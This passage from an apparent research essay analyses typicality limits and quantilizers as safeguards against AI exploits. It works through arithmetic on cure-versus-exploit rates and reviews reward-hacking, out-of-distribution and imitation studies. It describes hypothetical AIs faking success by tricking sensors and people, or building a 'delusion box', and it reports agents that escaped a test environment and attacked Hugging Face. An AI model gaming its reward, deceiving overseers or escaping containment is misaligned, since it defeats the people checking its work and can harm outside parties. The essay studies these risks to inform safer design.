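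Features of appearance cannot meet these conditions, because a poisoned burrito can look just like a safe one. So Yudkowsky wants an AI to judge similarity by the causes of its observations, here the burrito and its contents.

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues sketched how an AI might learn features of this kind for the task of putting a sandwich in a room. A person puts a real sandwich there, which gives the AI one state of the world, G, in which the task is certainly done. The AI summarizes each state S as a short list of numbers, φ(S), and scores the state by how close φ(S) is to φ(G). Whether this works depends on how the AI chooses φ.

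Suppose the AI tries to cheat by putting a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera, placing a rock of the right weight on the scale, and tricking a person into pressing the button that signals success. Its sensor readings would match those from a real sandwich. But if the AI moved the camera, it would see that the picture was paper, whereas a real sandwich would still look like a sandwich. So if the AI chooses features that help it predict what it would observe after various actions, the fake should end up far from G and the real sandwich close to it. A new sandwich would still pass, even though it is not the one the person supplied.

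The same features fail if the AI unplugs its sensors and connects itself to a virtual world it made, which Taylor and colleagues call a delusion box. The AI can program this world so that, whatever action it takes, every future observation matches what a real sandwich would produce. Features that predict future observations then cannot distinguish the delusion from a real sandwich.

Taylor and colleagues suggest a repair that uses the past as well as the future. Just before the AI enters the virtual world, it could still see that there is no sandwich on the real table, so that earlier state should be far from G. If the features can change only slowly, the deluded state must be close to the earlier one, and therefore also far from G. They consider the idea worth exploring, but say it needs more work to formalize and test. They add that an AI has little reason to build a virtual world when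 making a sandwich is easier, but might well do so if its task were very difficult. This is awkward for defenders of typicality limits, because people want superhuman AI for very difficult tasks.

### Whether learned features separate the familiar from the foreign

Researchers who build image classifiers face a milder version of this problem. They want a system to detect when a picture is of a kind that was not in its training data, and many do this by comparing the new picture's features with those of the training pictures.

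Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this approach is unsound. They trained a classifier on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, because the classifier had never needed to learn the difference. A standard detector scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

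They also tested four classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each classifier, they trained a simple linear detector on both familiar and foreign images. This gave the detector information that a real one would not have, but it still could not clearly separate the two kinds of image on the harder sets. Keeping only the most relevant features improved a standard method by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best features for spotting one set of foreign images made the method worse at spotting others. Developers who want to exclude exploits nobody has thought of would therefore struggle to choose which features to keep.

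These results count against features that a system happens to pick up while learning something else. Suitable features may still exist, and Li and colleagues themselves say that a dog should clearly be distinguishable from cars and trucks. But a typicality limit on a strong optimizer would face a harder test than these detectors did, because no one in the experiments was searching for a dog that would pass as a cat.

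Results also depend heavily on what one wants to exclude. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* that the choice of foreign images affected the results more than the choice of detection method. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) compared how well four methods detected different departures from a reference set of photographs of certain kinds of object. Sketches of the same kinds of object were easier to detect than photographs of new kinds. If typicality limits behaved similarly, they might stop a harmless result in an unusual format while letting through a dangerous one that looked normal.

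A change of kind and a change of style can have separate thresholds. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) gives each image two scores, one for its distance in meaning from the nearest reference image and one for its distance in surface qualities. It divides each scale into eight levels, making 64 combinations. A drug developer could similarly let a compound's effect on tumours vary freely while holding its toxicity within the range of existing medicines. Tightening the toxicity threshold would then exclude many poisons and relatively few cures, so it would reduce danger more than usefulness. This is possible because people already know a good deal about testing for poison. Nobody has a comparable list of what to hold fixed for an act that stops every rival AI project.

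## The case that enough value lies inside past data

Perhaps nobody will find features that separate valuable new outcomes from exploits, and a safe limit will rule out both a cure for cancer and an act that stops every rival AI project. Developers could still accept the limit if the outcomes it allows are valuable enough. Defenders of this position reject the objection's first premise, that the outcomes worth wanting from a superhuman AI are the ones people have not managed to produce.

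### Ordinary work in very large amounts

People go without a lot of routine expert work because experts are slow and expensive. Suppose an AI could read medical scans only as well as an ordinary radiologist, and every thousand extra scans caught one cancer in time to save the patient. A hundred million extra scans would save 100,000 people, as many as a major new drug might, even though every reading would resemble ones radiologists have already made.

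Engineers already value imitation for this reason. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of methods for training a system on demonstrations, notes that surpassing the expert usually isn't the aim. An imitator can work where no expert is available, and on far larger versions of a problem than the expert could handle in practice. As a commercial example, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that within four years AI had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. That shows high demand for a familiar kind of work, but not how well a system under a strict typicality limit would do it.

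Reading more scans multiplies the harm as well as the benefit. If one reading in 10,000 led to a fatal, needless operation, the hundred million scans would lead to 10,000 deaths. The system would still save ten people for each one it killed, and a hospital that accepts those odds from its radiologists might accept them from an AI. But copies of one model would make the same mistake everywhere, perhaps for months before anyone noticed, while different radiologists make different mistakes. A limit on each reading would not prevent this, because each reading could look normal. Doing more ordinary work also won't help patients whose diseases no doctor can treat.

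### Averaging out experts' mistakes

A system that imitates people can sometimes do better than any of them. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed this with chess. The researchers took about a billion games played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023 and made training sets that included only players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. They trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, on each set to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The models never saw a board, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers rated each model by having it play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess engine Stockfish.

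The results depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours the most likely moves. At a temperature of 1, it picks each move about as often as the players would, while near 0 it almost always picks the most likely one. At 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. A player with a 450-point advantage would normally score more than 90% against the weaker opponent, so the first model was much stronger than the players it was trained on. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them.

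Zhang and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, a model that perfectly imitates a group of experts can never beat the best of them when sampled at a temperature of 1. The model chooses each move as often as the group does, so its expected result is the average of the experts' results, which cannot exceed the best expert's.

At a low temperature, a model trained to imitate players will nearly always choose the most common move. If 40% of players find the right move in some position and the other 60% are split evenly among ten different blunders, the model will nearly always play the right move. If all of the 60% make the same blunder, the model will nearly always make it too.

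This fits the researchers' results. Lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, from 37.8% to 40%, but by more than five points in some positions. The researchers suspect the third model failed because stronger players' choices vary less, leaving fewer random errors to average out.

The experiment also complicates the claim that usefulness falls as a limit tightens. A temperature near 0 limits each move very tightly, because it allows only the move that players are most likely to make, and it produced the best chess. Yet the resulting games are probably atypical as a whole, since players rated 1000 seldom get through a game without a blunder. Similarly, in the run of 1,000 heads from a biased coin, every flip gives the likelier result, but the sequence is still extraordinary.

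Removing unusual examples from the reference data can help in a similar way. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a robot-training method that ranks demonstrations by how isolated they are from their neighbours and accepts only the least isolated ones as reliable. The robot succeeded at a picking task 54% of the time when the method accepted 90% of the data and 85% of the time when it accepted 70%. Performance dropped sharply once the method accepted less than half, so some of the unusual demonstrations were evidently useful.

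Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, followed up the chess work by asking how else a model might outdo its sources. They invented a world of fictional people and places, created simulated experts who each knew part of it, and trained language models on what the experts wrote. They tested three routes:

| Route | What the experts were like | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
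| Averaging out errors | 100 experts, each right about 20% of the facts, with independent mistakes | More than 80% of answers correct |
| Relying on specialists | Many experts, each right about only 1% or 10% of the facts, who wrote mostly about what they knew | Nearly perfect accuracy |
| Combining knowledge | No expert knew both of the facts needed for an answer | 34% correct, against 20% for simple shortcuts |

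When most people share a misconception, a majority vote gives the wrong answer, but a model can still learn the truth if specialists write more about the subject than everyone else does.

The combined answers come closest to new science, because none of the experts could have given them. Accuracy rose above 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate fact before answering, which made the task easier because at least one expert knew each step. A typicality limit might well allow such answers, since they join known facts in a familiar way.

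Neither study showed a model going beyond what people collectively knew. Zhang and colleagues wrote that removing errors gives no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not devise, and Abreu and colleagues excluded the discovery of new skills from their framework. A vote among oncologists won't produce a cure that none of them has thought of. But if two oncologists each know half of a cure, a model trained on the writings of both might combine the halves.

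### Many institutions instead of one act

Better medicine would not stop a rival from building a dangerous AI, which is why Yudkowsky wanted a pivotal act. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposes having many actors bring about the same kind of outcome. His example is an "AI immune system", a much more secure internet with a network of devices that could use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one laboratory imposed it on the world, but Critch would call it a pivotal process if several companies and governments each designed, built or installed part of it.

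He thinks the process would be safer because it would not change the whole world at once. A laboratory that planned to burn everyone else's GPUs would frighten its rivals into racing to act first. It would also have to hire people willing to violate property rights and national borders, and then trust them with its most powerful technology. Christiano similarly worries that a laboratory strong enough to restrict the world's computers by force could dictate anything else it liked, and that governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence.

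Limiting an AI to outputs typical of past data might hinder a pivotal process relatively little. The AI could look for software flaws, draft technical standards and help engineers with designs, while legislatures and companies decided what to do with the results. Its own contributions could be quite ordinary even though the final outcome would be unprecedented.

Yudkowsky replied in a comment on the essay that such plans sound less frightening than burning all GPUs only while they remain vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. Another commenter argued that computers would have to do most of the monitoring, and that any system complex enough to recognize a rogue AI would probably be complex enough for the AI to hack. Critch deliberately didn't address whether his example would be sufficient, and he didn't predict that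 the coordination would succeed. So he makes a better case for preferring many actors to one than for the claim that ordinary contributions would be enough.

### Help with alignment research

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano predicts that AI systems will start making small contributions to research, by suggesting ideas, noticing problems with them and proposing changes, well before they can double the pace of AI research. By the time they can, he expects them to greatly speed up alignment research too.

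Researchers work on alignment every day, and the record of past research contains plenty of examples. Christiano, who wasn't defending typicality limits, points out that there is also plenty of this work to do. Researchers can already experiment on small models of alignment failures, and they have theoretical questions they can't answer and standards for understanding AI systems that they can't yet meet.

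Faster research makes people safer only if alignment research speeds up more than work on dangerous abilities. If, at today's pace, alignment needs ten more years and dangerous AI needs six, doubling the speed of both brings dangerous AI in three years and alignment in five. Someone would have to direct more of the AI labour to alignment, and they might not have long to do it. Christiano thinks that AI could go from doing a tiny minority of intellectual work to a large majority within a few years. He also grants that AI help doesn't make the problem go away, because if people can't solve alignment, it isn't obvious why AIs would.

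The plan also needs a system good enough to do research but not yet far beyond its makers. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suspects it would be hard to stop there. If developers found a way to generate much better training data, gradual progress might end in a sudden jump. A typicality limit could in principle keep a system's research at a human level even after its underlying ability had jumped, but only at the companies that used one.

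### Adding the AI's own work to the reference data

A fixed reference distribution reflects what people could do when the data was collected. Marks (2022), in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, suggested letting the distribution grow. He starts with an agent that imitates scored records of people performing a task. When asked for a high score, the agent behaves like a person who does the task well. It also picks up values that the score leaves out. For example, if the people in the records never knock over a vase, the agent probably won't either. But it can't do much better than the best of those people.

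To get further, Marks would let the agent attempt the task, add its attempts to the data and continue training. In the version he prefers, the agent always aims for a high percentile of the scores seen so far, such as the 95th, which makes it a quantilizer with a steadily improving reference distribution. He hopes new behaviour would spread slowly, because at first it would still look unusual to the agent, giving people time to penalize anything bad. The method needs tasks that people can already perform safely, even if badly. Marks thinks running a company might qualify but is less sure about managing a smart power grid.

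But people vouched for the original records, not for the agent's additions. Marks acknowledges that after enough training the agent might treat deception or broken vases as normal. One of his suggestions is to draw a fixed share of the data, perhaps half, from the original human records.

That would slow the drift but might not stop it. If the agent imitates its data perfectly and always aims for the top 5% of scores, its first attempts will match the top 1 in 20 human attempts. If it then trains only on its own latest attempts, the second round will match the top 1 in 400, and the fifth the top 1 in 3.2 million. If half of the data in every round is human, the fifth round will still match the top 1 in 211,000, because the agent's own attempts fill the upper end of the scale. By then, Taylor's bound would allow expected harm of up to 211,000 times the human level. Marks also considers aiming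 for a fixed score, which would stop both this climb and the improvement.

A commenter on *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* raised a different problem. People keep well away from the vase, so the data contain no examples of what to do beside it, and an agent that strayed too close might behave wildly. Marks had pointed out that language and image models given nonsense still tend to produce normal-looking results, but he called this weak evidence.

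### Asking people to approve unusual steps

Arbital suggested flagging atypical steps for people to check. People would then decide which of these steps to allow, but they would mainly see the steps on which their experience is least useful. Someone who has watched a thousand burritos being cooked can tell when a cook does something odd, but that experience won't help them judge a nanomachine that assembles a burrito. Yudkowsky and Christiano's disagreement about how well people can check an AI's plans therefore matters most for flagged steps. Arbital warns that the method would have "the standard problems with user checking".

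Flagging also reduces the benefits of volume. If an AI took a million steps a day and flagged 1% of them, people would have to review 10,000 steps a day. At five minutes each, that would take about 104 people working full time. The developer could loosen the typicality threshold to flag fewer steps, but more exploits might then pass without review.

Approvals can cause the same drift as Marks's method. In Arbital's account, a plan is conservative partly because it resembles plans that people have already approved, so one mistaken approval could make many similar bad plans look ordinary.

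Flagging also misses exploits that fall inside the boundary. To catch these, Arbital tentatively suggests treating an option as exceptional if it is the only one inside the boundary with some special property that the optimizer was looking for. This rule could run into odd problems of self-reference, because everything an AI plans has at least the special property of having been planned by that AI.

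### What rivals do

A limit hurts a developer most when its rivals don't have one. If it slowed a company's progress by a third, the company would be four months behind after a year. Amodei has written that leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so the company could lose its lead, and its customers might move to a less restricted system. If everyone adopted the same limit, no company would fall behind the others because of it, and the only loss would be the outcomes that the limit excluded.

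Several events in 2026 suggest that rivals' behaviour can change. They concerned the speed of AI development rather than how typical its results are, but they give some idea of whether competitors will accept a shared sacrifice.

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quoted Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, one Google employee signed even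 though he thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Acting on the endorsement is harder, partly because US antitrust law might treat an agreement among competitors to slow down as an agreement to restrict output, as the law firm Holland & Knight warned in *AI Pacing Agreements*. President Trump also rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*.

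At the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for legislation, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successors. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, although he still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported.

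Anthropic had already adopted a 14-day wait of its own. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the plan, notes that safety work is exempt. That exemption would give alignment research the kind of small head start that Christiano's hope requires. The account also notes that Google had released four new models since mid-October.

A law could bind every American company, but one that Trump opposed would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override his veto. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, writes that those votes would be hard to get even after the Democrats' large gains in the midterm elections. He reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, so public opinion may not be the obstacle.

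So competitors will sometimes accept a disadvantage before their rivals do. Anthropic did so with its delay, and OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents escaped a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But these companies lost only weeks, while a company under a typicality limit would give up whole classes of results for as long as the limit lasted. It would be more tempted to loosen the limit each time a rival produced such a result.

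A shared limit would also be harder to verify than a delay. An outsider can check fairly easily when a training run began. Checking a typicality threshold would require companies to agree on a reference distribution and a measure of likeness, then let someone inspect how each system applied them. Amodei wants to place independent evaluators inside AI companies with employee-like access, and they might be able to do this inspection.

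## How much usefulness a tighter limit costs, worked through with numbers

A company that tightened its typicality threshold would give up some useful results and avoid some disasters. According to the last two premises of the objection, a threshold tight enough to exclude exploits also excludes the valuable outcomes, and loosening it readmits both at about the same rate. For a quantilizer, simple arithmetic shows when this is true.

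### Two rare kinds of outcome

Suppose that each sample from the reference distribution has a probability v of being a valuable outcome, such as a cure, and a probability e of being an exploit. We call v and e the base rates, and all other outcomes ordinary. Suppose also that every exploit scores higher on the proxy than every valuable outcome, and that every valuable outcome scores higher than every ordinary one. This assumption is pessimistic because it means that selecting hard enough always ends in an exploit.

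The quantilizer's top fraction q includes exploits first, then valuable outcomes, then ordinary ones. If q is larger than v + e, the fraction contains all the exploits and all the valuable outcomes, so the chance of a valuable outcome is v/q and the chance of an exploit is e/q. If q is between e and v + e, the fraction contains no ordinary outcomes. The chance of an exploit is still e/q, and the chance of a valuable outcome is the remainder, (q − e)/q. If q is no larger than e, an exploit is certain.

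The objection is exactly right when q is above v + e, because doubling q then halves the chances of both an exploit and a valuable outcome. It is wrong when q is between e and v + e, because raising q then makes an exploit less likely and a valuable outcome more likely. The chance of a valuable outcome is therefore highest at q = v + e, where it equals v/(v + e).

The table takes v to be one in a million and compares two values of e.

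| q | Valuable, if e = 10<sup>−8</sup> | Exploit, if e = 10<sup>−8</sup> | Valuable, if e = 10<sup>−6</sup> | Exploit, if e = 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10<sup>−2</sup> | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10<sup>−4</sup> | 1% | 0.01% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 50% | 0.5% | 50% | 50% |
| 10<sup>−6</sup> | 99% | 1% | 0% | 100% |
| 10<sup>−8</sup> | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

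No setting of q rules out exploits, since even q = 1 leaves a chance e of picking one. The figures fit Taylor's general bound. MIRI explains that, under this bound, picking from the top 1% has at most 100 times the expected cost of sampling from the reference distribution.

When e is 10<sup>−8</sup>, loosening the limit from 10<sup>−4</sup> to 10<sup>−6</sup> multiplies both chances by about 100. But the chance of a cure rises by 98 percentage points, and the chance of an exploit rises by only one. So premise 5 can be true of the proportions even if loosening the limit is a good trade.

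When exploits are as common as valuable outcomes, the chance of success never exceeds 50%, even though cures are no rarer than before. The best attainable chance depends on the ratio v/e. If v were 10<sup>−12</sup> and e were 10<sup>−14</sup>, it would again be 99%, even though cures would be a million times rarer. So a quantilizer may still be able to produce a cure fairly safely when cures are extremely improbable under the reference distribution, though the search would take longer.

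Changing q cannot make valuable outcomes more than v/e times as likely as exploits. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that common safeguards in language-model training, such as stopping early or penalizing a model for moving away from its starting point, cap the gain but cannot distinguish a model that earned its reward from one that hacked it. The paper proposes scoring answers along several dimensions, so that an imbalance between the scores can reveal an exploit.

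In the quantilizer example, suppose v and e are equal and a better score of this kind ranks 90% of the exploits below the valuable outcomes. The best attainable chance of success would then rise from 50% to 91%, because only a tenth of the exploits would remain at the top. Removing 90% of the exploits from the reference distribution would have the same effect.

### What a 1% chance of an irreversible exploit is worth

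At the best setting in the first example, a cure comes with about a 1% chance of an exploit. Let B be the benefit of a cure and L the loss from an exploit. For any q of at least v + e, the expected gain is (vB − eL)/q, and whether it is positive doesn't depend on q. With v/e at 100, the system is worth running only if L is less than 100 times B. If L is greater than that, tightening the limit reduces the expected loss, but not running the system would be better.

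Running a tightly limited system until it produces either a cure or an exploit carries the same risk as a single run at the best setting. At q = 10<sup>−4</sup>, each run has a 1% chance of producing a cure and a 0.01% chance of producing an exploit. A developer who keeps going until one or the other turns up will need about 100 runs on average, and will end with the exploit about 1% of the time. The extra runs do give people more chances to inspect what the system is doing, which might be very valuable. But if the developer wants cures for 100 diseases, and each search carries the same risk, the chance of at least one exploit is about 63%.

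Yudkowsky's standard for a pivotal act tolerates a risk of almost 50%, so a 1% risk would be excellent by that standard. Any task for which v is larger than e would also meet it, provided the developer could find the right q.

The risk is harder to justify for a cancer cure. A 1% chance of killing everyone alive means about 80 million expected deaths, roughly as many as cancer causes in eight years. If ordinary research would take 30 years to find the cure, the gamble looks favourable by this count. However, the count leaves out everyone who would have been born later. Anyone who gives those lives much weight will want v/e to be far higher than 100, or will prefer to wait.

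### Setting the limit without knowing the base rates

Demski and Garrabrant describe how a developer could choose the fraction q from an acceptable level of risk. If the proxy overestimates outcomes by at most c on average under the reference distribution, then selecting from the top fraction q leads to an expected overestimate of at most c/q. A developer who will accept a risk of r can set q to c/r. In the cure example, q is e/r, and the chance of a cure is r × v/e as long as q is at least v + e. If v/e is 100, a developer who will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of an exploit gets a 1% chance of a cure.

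They also ask how anyone would estimate c or choose r. An error could be very harmful. A developer who believes that e is 10<sup>−8</sup> would set q to about 10<sup>−6</sup> and expect to succeed 99% of the time. If e is really 10<sup>−6</sup>, every result will be an exploit.

This helps explain why they warn of a "(possibly sudden) failure". If a developer tests the first system 1,000 times at q = 10<sup>−4</sup>, it will produce about ten cures and has a 90% chance of producing no exploits. The results will look better with each loosening until a hundredfold cut in q has raised the success rate from 1% to 99%. But another hundredfold cut will take the success rate to zero. Most of that fall comes at the end, when halving q from 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> to 10<sup>−8</sup> takes the success rate from 50% to zero.

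The single peak occurs in other cases too. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for three ways of selecting among a language model's sampled answers, the expected true reward has at most one peak as selection gets stronger. It also provides an algorithm for finding the peak, HedgeTune, which requires both the proxy score and the true score for a set of answers. Developers can collect these scores for essays or computer code, but they can hardly collect examples of an exploit that kills everyone.

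Without such examples, a careful developer has to plan for the worst plausible case. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers a developer who knows only roughly how far the proxy is from the true goal. To be certain of avoiding harm, the developer must stop optimizing before any of the possible goals begins to suffer, even though most of them would still be improving. Suppose someone knows only that e is between 10<sup>−8</sup> and 10<sup>−6</sup> and refuses to accept more than a 1% risk. They must set q at 10<sup>−4</sup>, which gives a 1% chance of a cure. If e is in fact 10<sup>−8</sup>, they could have had a 99% chance at q = 10<sup>−6</sup>, so they would lose nearly all of the usefulness because of their uncertainty about exploits.

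### When plain imitation is better

A quantilizer at q = 1 imitates the reference distribution, so a smaller q is worth the added risk only if it brings enough benefit. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divides the true value of an action into its proxy score and a hidden part that the score leaves out. Suppose the hidden part is never positive and averages no less than −k under the reference distribution. A quantilizer's average true value is then at least its average proxy score minus k/q, while imitation's is at least its average proxy score minus k. Quantilizing therefore has the better guarantee only if it raises the average proxy score by more than k(1/q − 1).

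Suppose scores follow a bell curve and k is a tenth of a standard deviation. All figures below are in standard deviations.

| Fraction selected, q | Rise in average score | Possible extra hidden loss | Guaranteed gain over imitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 1.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 9.90 | −7.23 |

The average score rises slowly as q shrinks, while the possible loss rises about tenfold for each tenfold reduction in q. Under this guarantee, quantilizing is worthwhile only where fairly common actions, here roughly the top fifth, clearly beat imitation. To justify a q of one in a million, the selected actions would have to score about 100,000 standard deviations above the average. That could not happen if scores followed a bell curve. But the value of scientific results is probably much more uneven than that, and a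 cure for cancer might be worth 100,000 times as much as a good ordinary paper.

The guarantee covers the worst case, in which all the hidden loss falls on the highest-scoring actions. If most of it falls elsewhere, a quantilizer could do well at a much smaller q, but the developer would need some reason to believe this. Carey also shows that if the hidden part can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

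### The cost of searching

Even a favourable ratio is of little use if the search takes too long. A quantilizer that works by sampling needs about 1/q samples to find one good enough, and the number of bits of selection is the base-2 logarithm of 1/q. Twenty bits therefore take about a million samples, and each further bit doubles the number. This is the reason for the complaint in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that quantilizers would be uncompetitive.

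How serious this is depends on the price of a sample. If a model could write out and score a plan for one cent, a million plans would cost $10,000, which is very little for a cancer cure. If scoring each plan took a $1,000 laboratory test, the bill would be $1 billion. And if only one plan in a trillion contained a cure, finding it would take about a trillion plans, which would cost $10 billion even at one cent each. The rarity of valuable outcomes therefore affects the cost of the search, whatever the ratio v/e. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggested training a second model on the selected outputs, so the developer would pay for much of the search only once.

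In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) study a common method that draws N answers from a language model and returns the one with the highest predicted reward. They point out that N must be very large if the model gives good answers much less probability than the system it is meant to match does.

Drawing more answers also strengthens the selection, so a developer can draw too many. With v at 10<sup>−6</sup> and e at 10<sup>−8</sup>, the highest-scoring of a million answers is a cure 63% of the time and an exploit 1% of the time. With 100 million answers, it is a cure 37% of the time and an exploit 63% of the time. A quantilizer avoids this because q stays fixed however many answers it draws. Sriraman and Block's variant penalizes answers that are unlikely under the original model, and they prove that its performance does not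 decline as N grows if the reward model ranks typical pairs of answers fairly accurately.

The performance measure here is how often a judge would prefer the system's answer to a comparison answer. That makes sense for chatbots, but a catastrophic answer counts as one lost comparison, the same as a slightly dull one. A method could be optimal by this measure and still be far too risky for a superhuman system.

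*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects quantilizers and similar designs as sacrificing too much usefulness, because they restrict an agent's planning and execution uniformly. The arithmetic partly supports this objection. Suppose a developer sets q at 10<sup>−4</sup> to guard against exploits in one task. In another task that has no exploits, and where solutions are one in a million, the same q reduces a certain success to a 1% chance. Setting q separately for each task would avoid this loss, but only if the developer knew which tasks had no exploits.

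### A hard cutoff with a full optimizer inside it

Conservative concepts, by contrast, rule out some outcomes completely and let the AI choose the highest-scoring outcome that remains. Its choice then doesn't depend on how common each kind of outcome is. If 100,000 cures and one higher-scoring exploit remain, an agent that picks at random will choose the exploit once in 100,001 tries on average, while a full optimizer will choose it every time.

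A threshold works only if the best-scoring outcome it allows is valuable. If every exploit outscores every valuable outcome, then some valuable outcome must be more typical than every exploit. But an exploit that scores lower than an allowed cure does no harm, because the optimizer will select the cure. So in general, some valuable outcome must be more typical than every exploit that outscores it.

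If we again score outcomes from 0 to 100 for likeness to the past, and the most typical cure scores 40, there are three possibilities.

| World | Most typical exploit that outscores the cures | Thresholds that work | What tightening does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valuable first | 10 | Anything above 10, up to 40 | Removes exploits before it removes the last cure |
| Exploit first | 45 | None | Removes every cure before it removes the last exploit |
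| Both together | 39.9 | Only between 39.9 and 40 | Removes the last exploit and the last cure almost at once |

Premise 4 is false in the first world and true in the second. In the third, it is false in principle but true in practice, because nobody could set the threshold precisely enough.

The main reason to expect a system to find valuable outcomes before exploits is an intuition that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* attributes to earlier work by Taylor and her colleagues. Developers choose a proxy because it works in ordinary cases, so a system should have to search harder to find an exploit than to find what they wanted. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) offers some mathematical support. It considers an AI that scores outcomes instead of judging actions directly, and describes conditions under which almost any such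 score leads a sufficiently capable AI to catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour is safe. For example, a humanoid robot run by an untrained neural network will just fall over, but a superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary score might rearrange the world.

To make such a score safe at full capability, the designer would have to supply a prohibitive amount of information about what people want. But Marklund and colleagues also find that limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount both averts catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. Their result is about limits on capability, though, and a limit on typicality might not have the same effect. Developers would also still have to find the right amount.

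Exploits might come first because cheating is often easier than succeeding, and because people do it too. Researchers have fabricated many clinical results, but none has found a general cure for cancer. If an AI's score depended on reported trial results, a faked trial would score highly and be quite typical of the past. People know about fraud and could make the score depend on independent replication, so a faked trial might no longer outscore a real cure. But they would also have to guard against every other familiar way of cheating.

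Cures and exploits might become available at about the same threshold if likeness to past data has little to do with danger. *MONA* (2025), which proposes a different way to prevent reward hacking, argues that methods that keep an AI's behaviour close to that of a safe starting system use a measure of distance unrelated to risk. Suppose cures and exploits are scattered over the scale in the same random way. The chance that the most typical of them is a cure is then the share of them that are cures, so with 100 cures for every exploit, a threshold that allows a cure but no exploit exists 99% of the time. But the gap between the most typical cure and the most typical exploit could be tiny. If 100,000 cures and 1,000 exploits were spread evenly between 0 and 60, the most typical exploit would on average be only about 0.06 points below the top of that range.

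I suspect the answer depends on the difficulty of the task. Fakes may be about equally typical on easy and hard tasks, while real solutions probably become less typical as tasks get harder. If a faked trial always scores 30 for likeness to past data, a threshold could exclude it and still allow a slightly better blood-pressure drug that scores 70. But any threshold that allows a cancer cure scoring 20 would also allow the fake. Developers could lower the fake's score by judging likeness on features that fraud does not reproduce, such as patients' survival years later.

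## Experiments on closeness to past behaviour and performance

These calculations used invented base rates because nobody knows how often plans that resemble past medicine would contain a cure or an exploit. Researchers can measure something similar in small tasks where the true score is known. They let a system move a known distance from its reference distribution and record how its proxy score and true score change.

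### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how far a developer can optimize a language model against a reward model before the answers get worse. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these labels. They then optimized a language model for the proxy score and tracked the gold score.

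They measured the language model's distance from its starting point by **KL divergence**, which is the logarithm of how many times more probable an output is under the optimized model than under the starting model, averaged over the optimized model's outputs. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a limit of fewer nats keeps the model closer to its starting point. A quantilizer that picks from the top fraction q is ln(1/q) nats from its reference distribution, so one that picks from the top 1% is 4.6 nats away.

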